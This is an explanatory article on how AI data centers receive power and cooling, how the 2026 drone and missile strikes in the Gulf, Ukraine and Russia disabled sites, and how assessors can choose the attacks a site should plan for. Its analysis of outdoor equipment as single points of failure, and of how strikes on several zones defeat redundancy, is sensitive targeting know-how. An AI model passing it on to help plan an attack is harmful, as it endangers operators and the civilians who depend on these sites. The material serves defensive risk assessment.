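# Physical vulnerability of AI data centers to drone and missile attack

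## How an AI data center gets its power and cooling

A data center is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. An AI data center is a newer, usually much larger kind that companies build to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of its computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. If the power or cooling fails, the chips stop within seconds or minutes, even if every computer is intact.

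That dependence became a military concern in 2026, when drones and missiles damaged data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. Small drones are light, usually battery-powered aircraft like those hobbyists fly, and their operators typically steer them from fairly close by. Long-range one-way drones carry an explosive charge to a distant target and explode on impact. Missiles are guided weapons powered by rockets or jet engines, and are generally faster and more expensive than drones.

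### How an AI site differs from a cloud site

An ordinary cloud site runs many small, separate jobs, such as websites, email and business software, while an AI site can use most of its machines for one job. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a site where a single network joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively one supercomputer.

Training, the process of building a model, needs such a machine. The chips take in text, images or video as small units called tokens. They predict the next token, compare the prediction with the right answer and adjust the model, trillions of times over. They exchange results constantly, so a fault in one part of the cluster can halt the whole run. Operators then restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. Inference is using a finished model to answer people's requests. Each request occupies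 relatively few chips for a short time, so losing some machines reduces the number of users a site can serve but may not stop the service.

AI racks draw far more power than typical server racks. Racks are the tall metal cabinets that hold servers, and the power a rack draws is a fair measure of the heat that must be removed from it. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), data center operators' most common racks averaged just over 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 kilowatts excluding a small number of very dense sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kilowatts per rack for the company's new AI sites. NVIDIA's current GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 AI chips (GPUs) and 36 conventional processors to work as one machine. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes the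 cooling at 227 kilowatts per rack, roughly twenty times the survey average.

Whole sites have grown to match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the three largest AI data centers it follows had about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts of power for computing in November 2026. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The estimates exclude cooling and electrical losses, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20 percent at peak for the biggest cloud companies. That would bring the largest site to about 1,240 megawatts. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

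### From the grid to the chip

Sites that draw 100 megawatts or more need their own substation and a connection to the high-voltage transmission grid (IEEE, *Data Center Power*). The electricity then passes through a series of steps, each at a lower voltage and a higher current than the last. The figures in the table come from two 2026 reviews, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* and Song, Kong and colleagues' *From Grid to Chip*.

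| Equipment | What it does | Voltage it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Connects the site to the transmission grid | Thousands of volts or more |
| Transformer | Lowers the voltage to one the building can use | About 480 V, alternating current |
| Switchgear | Routes electricity through breakers and switches, and cuts off faults | Unchanged |
| UPS (uninterruptible power supply) | Carries the load on batteries until generators start | Unchanged |
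| Rack power supply | Converts alternating to direct current | 48 V, with newer designs moving to 800 V |
| Converters next to the chip | Make the last reductions | About 12 V, then about 1 V |

The UPS converts incoming alternating current to direct current and then back again, with a battery connected to the direct-current stage. Because the battery is already connected, the servers' power isn't interrupted when the grid fails. Meanwhile, diesel generators start up, and an automatic transfer switch moves the site over to them. Ride-through time is how long a system keeps working after its supply of power or cooling stops. For the UPS, it has to be longer than the generators take to start. Many AI racks also hold some energy storage, but *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* estimates that storage at this level lasts only milliseconds to seconds. It smooths sudden swings in the chips' demand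 but can't replace the UPS.

The move to 800 volts reduces the current a rack needs, because current equals power divided by voltage. A rack drawing one megawatt at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes, which takes an impractical amount of copper. At 800 volts, the same rack needs 1,250 amperes. Song and colleagues note that direct current is harder to interrupt during a fault, so these systems need more careful protection. The change also affects repairs, since spare parts from an older site may not fit a newer one.

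Some AI sites leave out much of this backup. At one of its new sites, Microsoft decided against generators, UPS systems and dual power feeds for the GPUs because it considered the local grid reliable enough. The company cites availability of 99.99 percent, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. That figure describes the grid under normal conditions and is a poor guide to its reliability under attack. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup generators often match a site's peak load but increasingly fall well short at the largest AI sites.

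How far this will spread is debatable. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) predicts that most builders will keep their backup power, because the computers cost far more than the equipment protecting them, which makes any outage expensive. Uptime Institute certifies data centers for reliability, so it has an interest in that prediction, but its cost argument is reasonable. Either way, anyone assessing an AI site cannot assume that it has backup generators.

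### From the chip to the outside air

Air cannot carry heat away fast enough from racks this dense, so operators cool them with liquid. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes the usual arrangement from the point of view of an operator, Equinix. Coolant runs through each rack and absorbs heat from the chips through metal plates. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps with a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a separate water loop before returning to the racks. The two liquids never mix, so the operator can keep the coolant near the chips very clean and at the right pressure and temperature.

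The second loop carries the heat to equipment that removes it. At many sites this is a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that cools the water before it goes back inside. The chiller releases the heat through fans that blow outside air across hot coils or through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. Microsoft says one of its AI sites has 172 outdoor fans, each 20 feet across.

Free cooling does the same job with outside air instead of refrigeration. In the direct form, outside air passes through the servers. Microsoft uses outdoor air for the conventional servers that make up about a tenth of its capacity at that site. AI racks are moving toward an indirect form, in which outside air cools the liquid coolant. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at 45°C. Outside air is nearly always cooler than that, so the coolant can release its heat without a chiller for most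 of the year. NVIDIA's head of data center cooling told Business Today (2026) that some climates may still need chillers about 1 percent of the time. Indirect free cooling removes much of the refrigeration, but it still needs pumps and outdoor fans, and the racks have no fans of their own.

Every pump, fan and chiller runs on electricity, so damage to electrical equipment alone can stop a site's cooling. Song and colleagues put cooling at as much as 10 to 20 percent of a data center's total consumption. A broken pipe or a row of wrecked fans can also force the operator to shut the racks down, even if the power supply is intact.

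### What the spare equipment is for

Data centers normally guard against breakdowns with redundancy, meaning more equipment than the load requires. N is just enough equipment to carry the load, N+1 adds one spare unit, and 2N is two complete sets, either of which can run the site by itself. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44 percent of operators said 2N was their most common arrangement for power equipment and 40 percent said N+1. Coolant distribution units usually have spare pumps too.

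Designers try to eliminate single points of failure, meaning any piece of equipment whose loss alone stops the site or a large part of it. Uptime Institute (2021) grades designs on how well they do this, using four Tiers. A Tier I site has a UPS, a generator and its own cooling. Tier II adds spare units. Tier III adds a second path for power and cooling, so that staff can take any component out of service for maintenance while the computers keep running. Tier IV must withstand "individual equipment failures" without any effect on the computing.

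That phrase is a fair summary of what the industry designs against, given its outage record. Of the operators in the 2026 survey who had suffered an outage in the previous three years, 56 percent blamed power for their most recent significant one. Only 85 people answered that question, so the exact share is imprecise, but power has been the leading cause since 2020. The most common power problems are failures of UPS units, transfer switches and generators. Of those who had an outage, 89 percent thought better management or configuration would have prevented it. Physical attack is not among the causes the survey reports, even though the survey ran in April and May 2026, after the first strikes in the Gulf. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre resilience means more than uptime* argues that the risks have widened since those attacks, but the industry still defines resilience as it did before.

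### Why one strike can defeat the spares

Redundancy works when faults occur independently. If a site needs ten chillers and installs eleven, it can lose one to a failed compressor and still have enough cooling, and a second is unlikely to fail before the first is repaired. But a fire or explosion can disable two adjacent chillers at once, leaving the site with nine and short of cooling on a hot day, however reliable each machine was. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units meant to back each other up. A 2N design has the same weakness if its two sets of equipment share a room, a yard or a cable route.

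Tier IV sites are a partial exception, because they must keep their redundant systems physically isolated from one another so that a problem in one compartment doesn't spread, according to slides from Uptime Institute (2020). This isolation protects against a fire or a burst pipe, and it is probably the most useful protection an ordinary reliability standard offers against attack. But the Tier system specifies results and leaves the construction to the owner, so a Tier IV certificate alone is not evidence that the walls between compartments would withstand an explosion.

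The computers, which are the expensive part of an AI data center, sit indoors, but much of the equipment they need to run is difficult or impossible to enclose. Chillers and cooling towers need a large flow of open air, and diesel generators need air to burn fuel and somewhere to vent exhaust. Epoch AI finds that modern AI data centers usually have cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of generators alongside and a substation nearby. A few sites still operate without obvious outdoor cooling equipment, though Epoch AI expects this to become harder as racks get denser.

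In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin writes that data centers are so vulnerable because of their size, fixed location and integrated systems. Martin puts their historical average size at about 100,000 square feet; the Microsoft site with the 172 fans has 1.2 million square feet in three buildings. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, add that such sites depend on local power, water and data lines, which an attacker can also hit. Size can help on a campus where each building has its own transformers and cooling, because damage to one building may leave the others running. That advantage mostly disappears where the buildings share a substation or a chilled-water plant.

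### Regions and availability zones

Cloud companies have long assumed that a whole building will occasionally fail, so they spread their services across multiple buildings. They divide each geographic area, called a region, into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, says it has at least three zones in each region. According to its guide, *Availability Zones*, the zones are up to about 100 kilometers apart, share no generators or cooling equipment, and draw power from independent substations. They are still close enough to keep live copies of each other's data.

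This redundancy spans a metropolitan area, and it protects far better than a spare chiller does against a single event that disables several systems at once. The hazards AWS lists are failures of power, water and fiber-optic links, along with earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Unlike these hazards, an attacker can choose to hit sites in more than one zone, so a distance that protects against a tornado may not be enough in a war.

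AI training benefits less from zones than ordinary cloud services do. Its chips have to exchange results with very little delay, and Uptime Institute concludes that spreading a training job across several sites for resilience is a "non-starter", at least with current model designs. It considers inference less clear-cut, since the obstacle there is mainly the cost of keeping spare GPUs elsewhere. Microsoft has linked AI sites in different parts of the United States over a dedicated fiber network, but the purpose is to give large training jobs more computing power than one site can supply. A job that needs the GPUs at both sites has no spare set to fall back on, so losing either site would interrupt it.

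## What drone and missile strikes did to data centers in 2026

Iranian drones hit AWS data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers during a war, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Russia began a systematic campaign against data centers and telecom sites in Ukraine in September, and Ukrainian drones started hitting Russian ones in October.

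Most accounts of these strikes come from parties with a stake in them. An operator that admits a site is down is usually credible, because the admission drives customers away. But operators have reason to play down the damage, and armies have reason to exaggerate it or describe a civilian site as a military one.

### The Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On the afternoon of March 1, Gulf time, what AWS at first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. According to the AWS status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off the site's power, including its generators, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn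 it back on. Spare generators could not keep the site running because the firefighters had shut them all off.

AWS later said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike nearby had damaged equipment at a facility in Bahrain. Iran also fired ballistic missiles at the UAE that weekend, which may explain 404 Media's headline. The drone strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage at some sites. About 60 AWS services failed, and banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery companies that relied on them had outages.

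AWS first expected to restore connections within several hours. By March 2 it expected to need at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems and make sure its staff could work safely. By March 3 it was warning that recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

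The AWS Bahrain region suffered a second disruption on March 23, which AWS blamed on "the ongoing conflict" in a statement to The National's *Live updates* (2026). AWS did not say which site was affected or whether anything was damaged, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), so a direct hit that day is unconfirmed.

On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told the Financial Times the facility was Amazon's. The article also mentions missile attacks as a cause of the earlier AWS disruptions, but AWS's March statements mention only drones. *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026) called the April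 disruption temporary. That turned out to be wrong, as AWS said in September that the whole Bahrain region had become unavailable in April after disruption to a second availability zone. AWS gave only the month, so the April 1 fire is the likely cause, but this is unconfirmed.

Iran's intentions are clearer than those behind many of the later strikes, because its Revolutionary Guards said they targeted data centers that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work.

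The sites were still mostly offline on September 14, more than six months after the first strikes, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by MSN. The next day, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to anything that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working to recover the other two UAE zones, which the attacks had also affected, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report published in The Times of Israel. The company promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027. The National noted that AWS's plans for rebuilding were unclear.

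AWS said the damage in Bahrain spanned several availability zones (AZs) and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Having separate zones still gave customers some time to leave. AWS began recommending that they do so after it lost the first zone in March, and most had left before the second failed in April.

### Ukraine

Russia's targets in Ukraine were mostly hosting companies, telecom operators and the data centers where internet providers keep their core equipment. At least two of these data centers were in ordinary office buildings in Kyiv.

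Some of the damage came before the main campaign. A Russian attack on July 2 damaged an important Kyiv data center and disrupted several internet providers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. This was probably the cloud company De Novo's site, since InternetUA's chronology of the Kyiv strikes, *Хмарні мішені* (2026) ("Cloud targets"), lists an indirect hit there in early July. On September 11, drones damaged an engineering office belonging to Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Six days later, another attack hit a building that holds Kyivstar's equipment, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Офісну будівлю "Київстару" пошкоджено внаслідок атаки РФ на Дніпро 1 грудня*.

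A drone attack on September 23 disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes effects that varied widely between providers. Utels lost power at a damaged data center that housed its core equipment, but restored service to most customers in about two hours. Pavutyna had damage to critical equipment and communications lines at several sites, and nearly half its network went down temporarily. A third provider, Crazy Network, blamed its outage on a strike on a central internet exchange, where providers pass traffic to one another. Its customers lost service in Kyiv and two other regions.

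The next day, an attack damaged the main network node of another provider, Etherlink, which had to move the core of its network. The hosting company MiroHost said the strikes had destroyed the data center that held its Ukrainian equipment. It could not say when service there would return, but it hosted most of its customers abroad. CityHost, another hosting company, also lost equipment in a Kyiv data center.

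Cosmonova's data center survived one strike on September 25, but a second put it out of operation the next day. Cosmonova supplies services to broadcasters, so the strikes also disrupted television. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations at several Ukrainian media* reported that the channel Novyny.Live stopped broadcasting for a time and that the public broadcaster Suspilne lost the video players on its website. Several other channels were interrupted that day, although InternetUA does not attribute all of the interruptions to Cosmonova.

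On September 25, a drone damaged the Kyiv data center of Datagroup, a telecom operator, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Datagroup began repairs, but on the night of October 18–19 ballistic missiles hit the same data center. The company's chief executive declared it destroyed and impossible to restore, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Datagroup Kyiv data center destroyed in repeat Russian strike, beyond repair*. Services again ran from the backup sites. Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026) notes that Datagroup did not say whether the switch caused any outages, so customers may have noticed more disruption than the company's statement suggests.

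The data center at Kyiv's Parkovyi exhibition center suspended work after the strikes of September 23–26. It was attacked again on September 29 and had closed completely by October 1. Russian forces also attacked a data center of the mobile operator Vodafone Ukraine on September 27, and Omega Telecom's Kyiv site shut down in early October because of strike damage. InternetUA counts about ten Kyiv data centers damaged or destroyed during September, but says its list may be incomplete because some sites can't be identified under security restrictions.

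Russia's Defense Ministry has claimed several more hits, and CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) collects many of them. The ministry said it struck De Novo twice in September, but the company confirmed neither strike. It also named the data centers New-Telco and United DC as targets of the September 23 attack, and in early October it claimed to have hit a site belonging to the bank Ukrsibbank. In each case it said the site served Ukraine's armed forces or security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify this for New-Telco or United DC, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the data centers civilian infrastructure that people depend on for air-raid warnings. A site may carry both military and civilian traffic, and damage from a strike does not show what the site was used for.

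### Russia

Yandex, Russia's leading technology and AI company, runs its search engine, cloud service and YandexGPT family of AI models mostly from five large data centers. Drones hit three of them in four days, striking Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Some outlets reverse the first two dates, but the company's statement, reported in Kommersant's *«Яндекс» затруднился назвать сроки восстановления оборудования в дата-центрах* (2026), confirms that Sasovo was hit first.

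The Sasovo strike started a fire and halted the entire site, which houses tens of thousands of servers. Yandex said its core consumer services were unaffected, according to Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war*, but users reported trouble with its email, file storage and payments. The availability zone associated with Sasovo became completely unavailable. Yandex told cloud customers to use other zones but had to limit the creation of new virtual machines and databases, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. Outside organizations also had problems with their websites, including Russian Railways, the property site Cian and several news outlets.

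It isn't clear how quickly the computers stopped. UA.News' *Yandex cannot specify a timeline for the restoration of its data centers* dates the attack to the night of October 7–8 but the major internet outage to about 4 p.m. on October 8. Parts of the site may have kept running for hours, or the effects may have taken that long to reach other companies.

The intended target is also in some doubt. The data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool factory whose customers include defense companies, and regional officials reported only a fire at an industrial facility. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, the drones could have been meant for either the factory or the data center. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir make Yandex the more likely target, as does a remark by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.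 He did not explicitly claim the Sasovo strike, but The Free Press Journal reported that he said of Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, "We are responding".

Yandex said the drones had completely disabled "several data center modules" at its Kaluga site, while the rest of the site kept working. The company had designed the site for 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks. That part of it kept working suggests that dividing a large site into separate modules can contain damage, although Yandex has not said how far apart the modules are or whether they share power and cooling.

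The Vladimir strike shut down the whole data center and disrupted more than 80 services, including the voice assistant Alice, Yandex's music service, video calls, smart-home controls and the cloud interfaces through which other companies use YandexGPT. The Free Press Journal, drawing on the Kyiv Post, says people also reported failures in banking apps and at retail chains. The regional governor said the attack had damaged local substations and cut power to parts of the city. Yandex confirmed damage to its own infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Yandex says data center shut down after drone attack*, while its cloud service reported power disruptions in the zone. These statements do not establish whether damage at the site or the loss of grid power stopped the computers first.

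The effects appear to have accumulated. After losing Sasovo, Yandex could send customers to its remaining zones, but one of those also lost power within three days. As in Bahrain, the spare capacity that covered the first loss was also vulnerable to attack.

Yandex's services began to return gradually on October 11, according to 7info's *ВСУ вслед за дата-центрами «Яндекса» атаковали ЦОД Сбербанка*. Three days later the company was still restoring them and had sharply limited their features to keep them running. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) cites an estimate by the trade outlet CNews that rebuilding the sites could take up to six months if there were no new attacks. By November 10 Yandex had declared all its services restored, although the damage had permanently destroyed a small share of cloud customers' data. The company was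 spreading its computing across new locations, according to Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026), but gave no date for repairing the three data centers.

On October 14, drones attacked a data center at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. Reuters, in Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026), reported that the strike had not disrupted operations. This is weak evidence that the site can withstand an attack, because Sberbank was still building it and may have had few or no services there. UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank* suggests that parts of it may already have opened. There is no evidence linking Balakovo to the trouble some users had that day with the bank's online services, including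 its AI model GigaChat, which The Kyiv Independent reported in *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*.

The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* reports that photographs suggest the attack damaged the data center building and a hangar about 200 meters away. Sberbank has not described the damage. It had planned to finish construction in early 2027, and it is unknown whether the strike will delay that. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point presented the strike as a deliberate follow-up to the attacks on Yandex, but it also reported a hit on a nearby steel mill that night, so the data center was not the only target.

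### The first days of December

The reports from early December are much less certain. Russia's Defense Ministry said its drones had hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro overnight into December 2, and that the site helped Ukraine's armed forces process intelligence and satellite images. The regional governor mentioned only an office building fire that had started the previous evening. A Russian war correspondent guessed that this building was the data center the ministry meant, but 7info's *Александр Коц объяснил значение удара по дата-центру ВСУ* notes that this has not been independently confirmed. Kyivstar said an attack on December 1 had damaged its office building in Dnipro and killed a contractor, but that its network was working normally. The ministry, the governor and Kyivstar may all have been describing the same building.

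Vedomosti's *Армия России ударила по двум электроподстанциям и ЦОДу в Киевской области* (2026) reports that on December 3 the ministry claimed to have struck another data center, in Vyshhorod near Kyiv, and two electrical substations in and around the capital. Ukraine's emergency service put out a fire in Vyshhorod district after a Russian attack, but UA.News' *In the Kyiv region, a warehouse was extinguished following a Russian attack* (2026) describes the building as a warehouse. There is no evidence that the two reports concern the same place.

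On December 4, Ukraine's General Staff reported a hit near a data center and satellite antennas at a Russian military intelligence site in the Krasnodar region, according to Fakty ICTV's *Силы обороны поразили завод взрывчатки и арсенал ГРАУ в России* (2026). If the description is accurate, this data center belonged to a military installation, unlike the commercial sites hit earlier. Russia launched a large attack overnight into December 5. The Russian Defense Ministry's target list, published in AiF's *МО раскрыло цели массированного удара по объектам ВСУ на Украине*, includes three substations but no data center.

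### What stopped, what came back and what stayed down

The table lists the strikes by date, with the latest known state of repair. Entries marked "claimed" are hits that only a combatant has reported.

| Date | Operator and place | Reported damage | Services lost | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | AWS, UAE | Two sites struck; fire, structural and water damage | About 60 cloud services | One zone's data and resources inaccessible; work continuing on two others (September) |
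| March 1 | AWS, Bahrain | Equipment damaged by a nearby strike | Cloud services | First zone lost; region later failed |
| March 23 | AWS, Bahrain | Not disclosed | Cloud region disrupted again | Region later failed |
| April, probably April 1 | AWS, Bahrain | Second zone hit | Entire cloud region | Access cannot be restored; update due early 2027 |
| July 2 | Probably De Novo, Kyiv | Indirect damage | Several internet providers | Not reported |
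| September 11 and 17 | Kyivstar, Kyiv area | Office and equipment building damaged | Not reported | Network working normally (December) |
| September 23 | Utels, Pavutyna and Crazy Network, Kyiv | Power lost; equipment and lines damaged | Part of an outage affecting about 100,000 households | Utels mostly back in two hours; others not reported |
| September 23–24 | Etherlink, MiroHost and CityHost, Kyiv | Network node damaged; hosting equipment destroyed | Internet access and web hosting | Etherlink moved its core; MiroHost gave no date |
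| September 25 and 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Damaged, then disabled | Television and online video | Out of operation; no reopening reported |
| September 25 and October 19 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, then destroyed | None reported by the company | Beyond repair; services run from backup sites |
| September 23–29 | Parkovyi, Kyiv | Repeated strikes | Data center services | Closed by October 1 |
| September 27 | Vodafone Ukraine, Kyiv | Extent not disclosed | Not reported | Not reported |
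| Late September | Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Strike damage, extent not disclosed | Data center services | Shut down in early October |
| September and early October | De Novo, New-Telco, United DC and Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Claimed by Russia | Not established | Not reported |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; entire site stopped | A cloud zone and many outside websites | Services restored by November; no date for the site |
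| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled | Some Yandex services | Services restored by November; no date for the modules |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Infrastructure damaged; entire site stopped | More than 80 services | Services restored by November; no date for the site |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Building apparently damaged during construction | None, according to the bank | Effect on the 2027 opening unknown |
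| December 2 | Unnamed data center, Dnipro | Claimed by Russia | Not established | Not reported |
| December 3 | Unnamed data center, Vyshhorod | Claimed by Russia | Not established | Not reported |
| December 4 | Russian military intelligence, Krasnodar region | Nearby hit claimed by Ukraine | Not established | Not reported |

Operators most often cite fire and loss of power when they explain why a site stopped. They rarely mention direct damage to servers at first, perhaps because they can't yet get inside to check. That makes early estimates unreliable, since a site that seems to need only its power restored may turn out to have water in its equipment or a damaged structure.

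Services that returned within hours or days generally did so because the operator could run them somewhere else. Datagroup switched to backup sites, Etherlink moved the core of its network, and most AWS customers rebuilt their systems in other regions. Yandex took longer, probably because it lost so much capacity at once. The damaged buildings recovered far more slowly, if at all. There is no public report of an operator fully repairing any of the worst-hit sites by early December, though Ukrainian companies might keep a repair quiet to avoid another attack.

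Repeat strikes complicate repairs. Cosmonova was hit again one day after its first strike, and Datagroup 24 days after its first. AWS in Bahrain was disrupted again after about three weeks. An operator that starts repairs immediately may expose its staff and new equipment to the next attack, but waiting leaves customers without the site for longer. A repair estimate that assumes no further strikes, like the six months for Yandex, is best read as a minimum during a war.

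### Which sites held AI hardware

Most of the damaged sites were ordinary cloud, hosting or telecom facilities. AWS's Gulf regions served general cloud customers, and AWS did not mention an AI training cluster in its statements about the damage. The Kyiv sites mainly handled internet traffic, websites and broadcasting.

The clearest exceptions are Sasovo and Vladimir. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which the company built with NVIDIA A100 chips and used to train YandexGPT. The third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir, according to Tom's Hardware. Yandex has not said whether any of them survived. Balakovo was due to receive what would be Russia's largest supercomputer, but not until 2027.

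The 2026 attacks are good evidence of how fire, lost power and repeat strikes can disable a data center, but they provide little evidence of how a large, liquid-cooled GPU cluster would fare. Even Chervonenkis, which ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021, would rank only about 101st now. The Kaluga site's full design capacity of 63 megawatts is less than a tenth of the power for computing alone at any of the three largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks. No strike in 2026 is known to have hit a site as large as those three, or one filled with racks as dense as NVIDIA's current models.

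## Deciding which attacks a site should plan for

No site can prepare for every attack, so an assessor picks a few planning cases, the kinds of attack that the site or its services should be able to survive. Four cases cover most data centers: an attack by a state at war nearby, an attack by a distant hostile state, an attack by a small group with commercial drones, and accidental damage from a strike on something else.

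Attacks on data centers are too few and too recent to give reliable odds. An assessor can only judge whether each case is more or less likely, using facts like those in the table.

| Planning case | What raises the likelihood | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| State at war nearby | Site within range; enemy bases in the host country; military customers; public threats | A lasting ceasefire; greater distance |
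| State far away | Large share of national computing; AI work that a rival fears | Risk of open war; easier ways to do harm, such as hacking |
| Small group with commercial drones | Local hostility; a famous owner | Short range and small loads; simpler means on the ground |
| Accidental damage | Bases, ports, substations or arms factories close by | Distance from such targets |

These judgments can go out of date within a day. In the Gulf, drones hit AWS data centers one day after the war with Iran began. It helps to decide in advance which events, such as a new threat or the end of a ceasefire, should prompt a reassessment.

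### A state at war nearby

An attack during a nearby war is the case with the most evidence, because states that were already fighting carried out all the confirmed strikes of 2026. A site can be hundreds of kilometers away and still be within reach, as Yandex and Sberbank sites were when Ukrainian drones flew that far from Ukrainian-held territory to reach them.

Data centers can be at risk even in a country that is not at war. Iran had no armed conflict with the UAE or Bahrain until it bombed them, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. It targeted the two countries because they hosted American bases.

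Military customers also make an attack on a site more likely, but the attacker may not know who the customers are. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defense institute, think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the AWS sites. Cloud companies don't publish customer lists, and they can move work between sites. But Amazon has a large contract to supply cloud services to the Pentagon. An assessor should therefore consider all of the operator's military contracts, even if none of the work takes place at the site being assessed.

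A public threat is a reason to raise the estimated likelihood of an attack, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety because threats can come too late. On March 11, ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" that named AWS and Oracle and, according to The Intercept (2026), included sites belonging to Microsoft and Google. AWS's Bahrain region was disrupted again on March 23, and according to Vogt and Kollars's article for the Modern War Institute, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes.

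Iran has since widened its threats. UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 17 American companies and the Emirati AI company G42 as potential targets. In October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, raised the possibility of attacks on data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables if war with the United States resumed. Mehr News' *Persian Gulf Internet, AI Infrastructures within Iran’s reach* presents these remarks as a new dimension of any future conflict.

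Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Its designers first planned a ten-square-mile site, according to Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, but the UAE is reportedly reviewing the plan. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei's threat should be taken seriously, in an interview that the Iranian site Tabnak carried in Persian. He said Iran could cause wide disruption, but distinguished this from systematically destroying the Gulf's digital infrastructure. He thought the warning was also meant to make Gulf governments oppose new American attacks.

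Most of the fighting between Iran and the United States ended after they signed a memorandum in June. An assessment of Stargate UAE should therefore give two risk ratings, one for the present and a much higher one for a renewed war. A campus takes years to build and operates for many more, so the second rating should guide its design.

### A state far away

A distant state may have missiles that can reach a site, but using them would mean open war with the host country. Vogt and Kollars therefore expect sites inside the United States and China to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks. They warn that this could change if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses. An attacker willing to risk open war would want a large effect, so a site's share of national computing probably matters more when the attacker is distant than in a war nearby.

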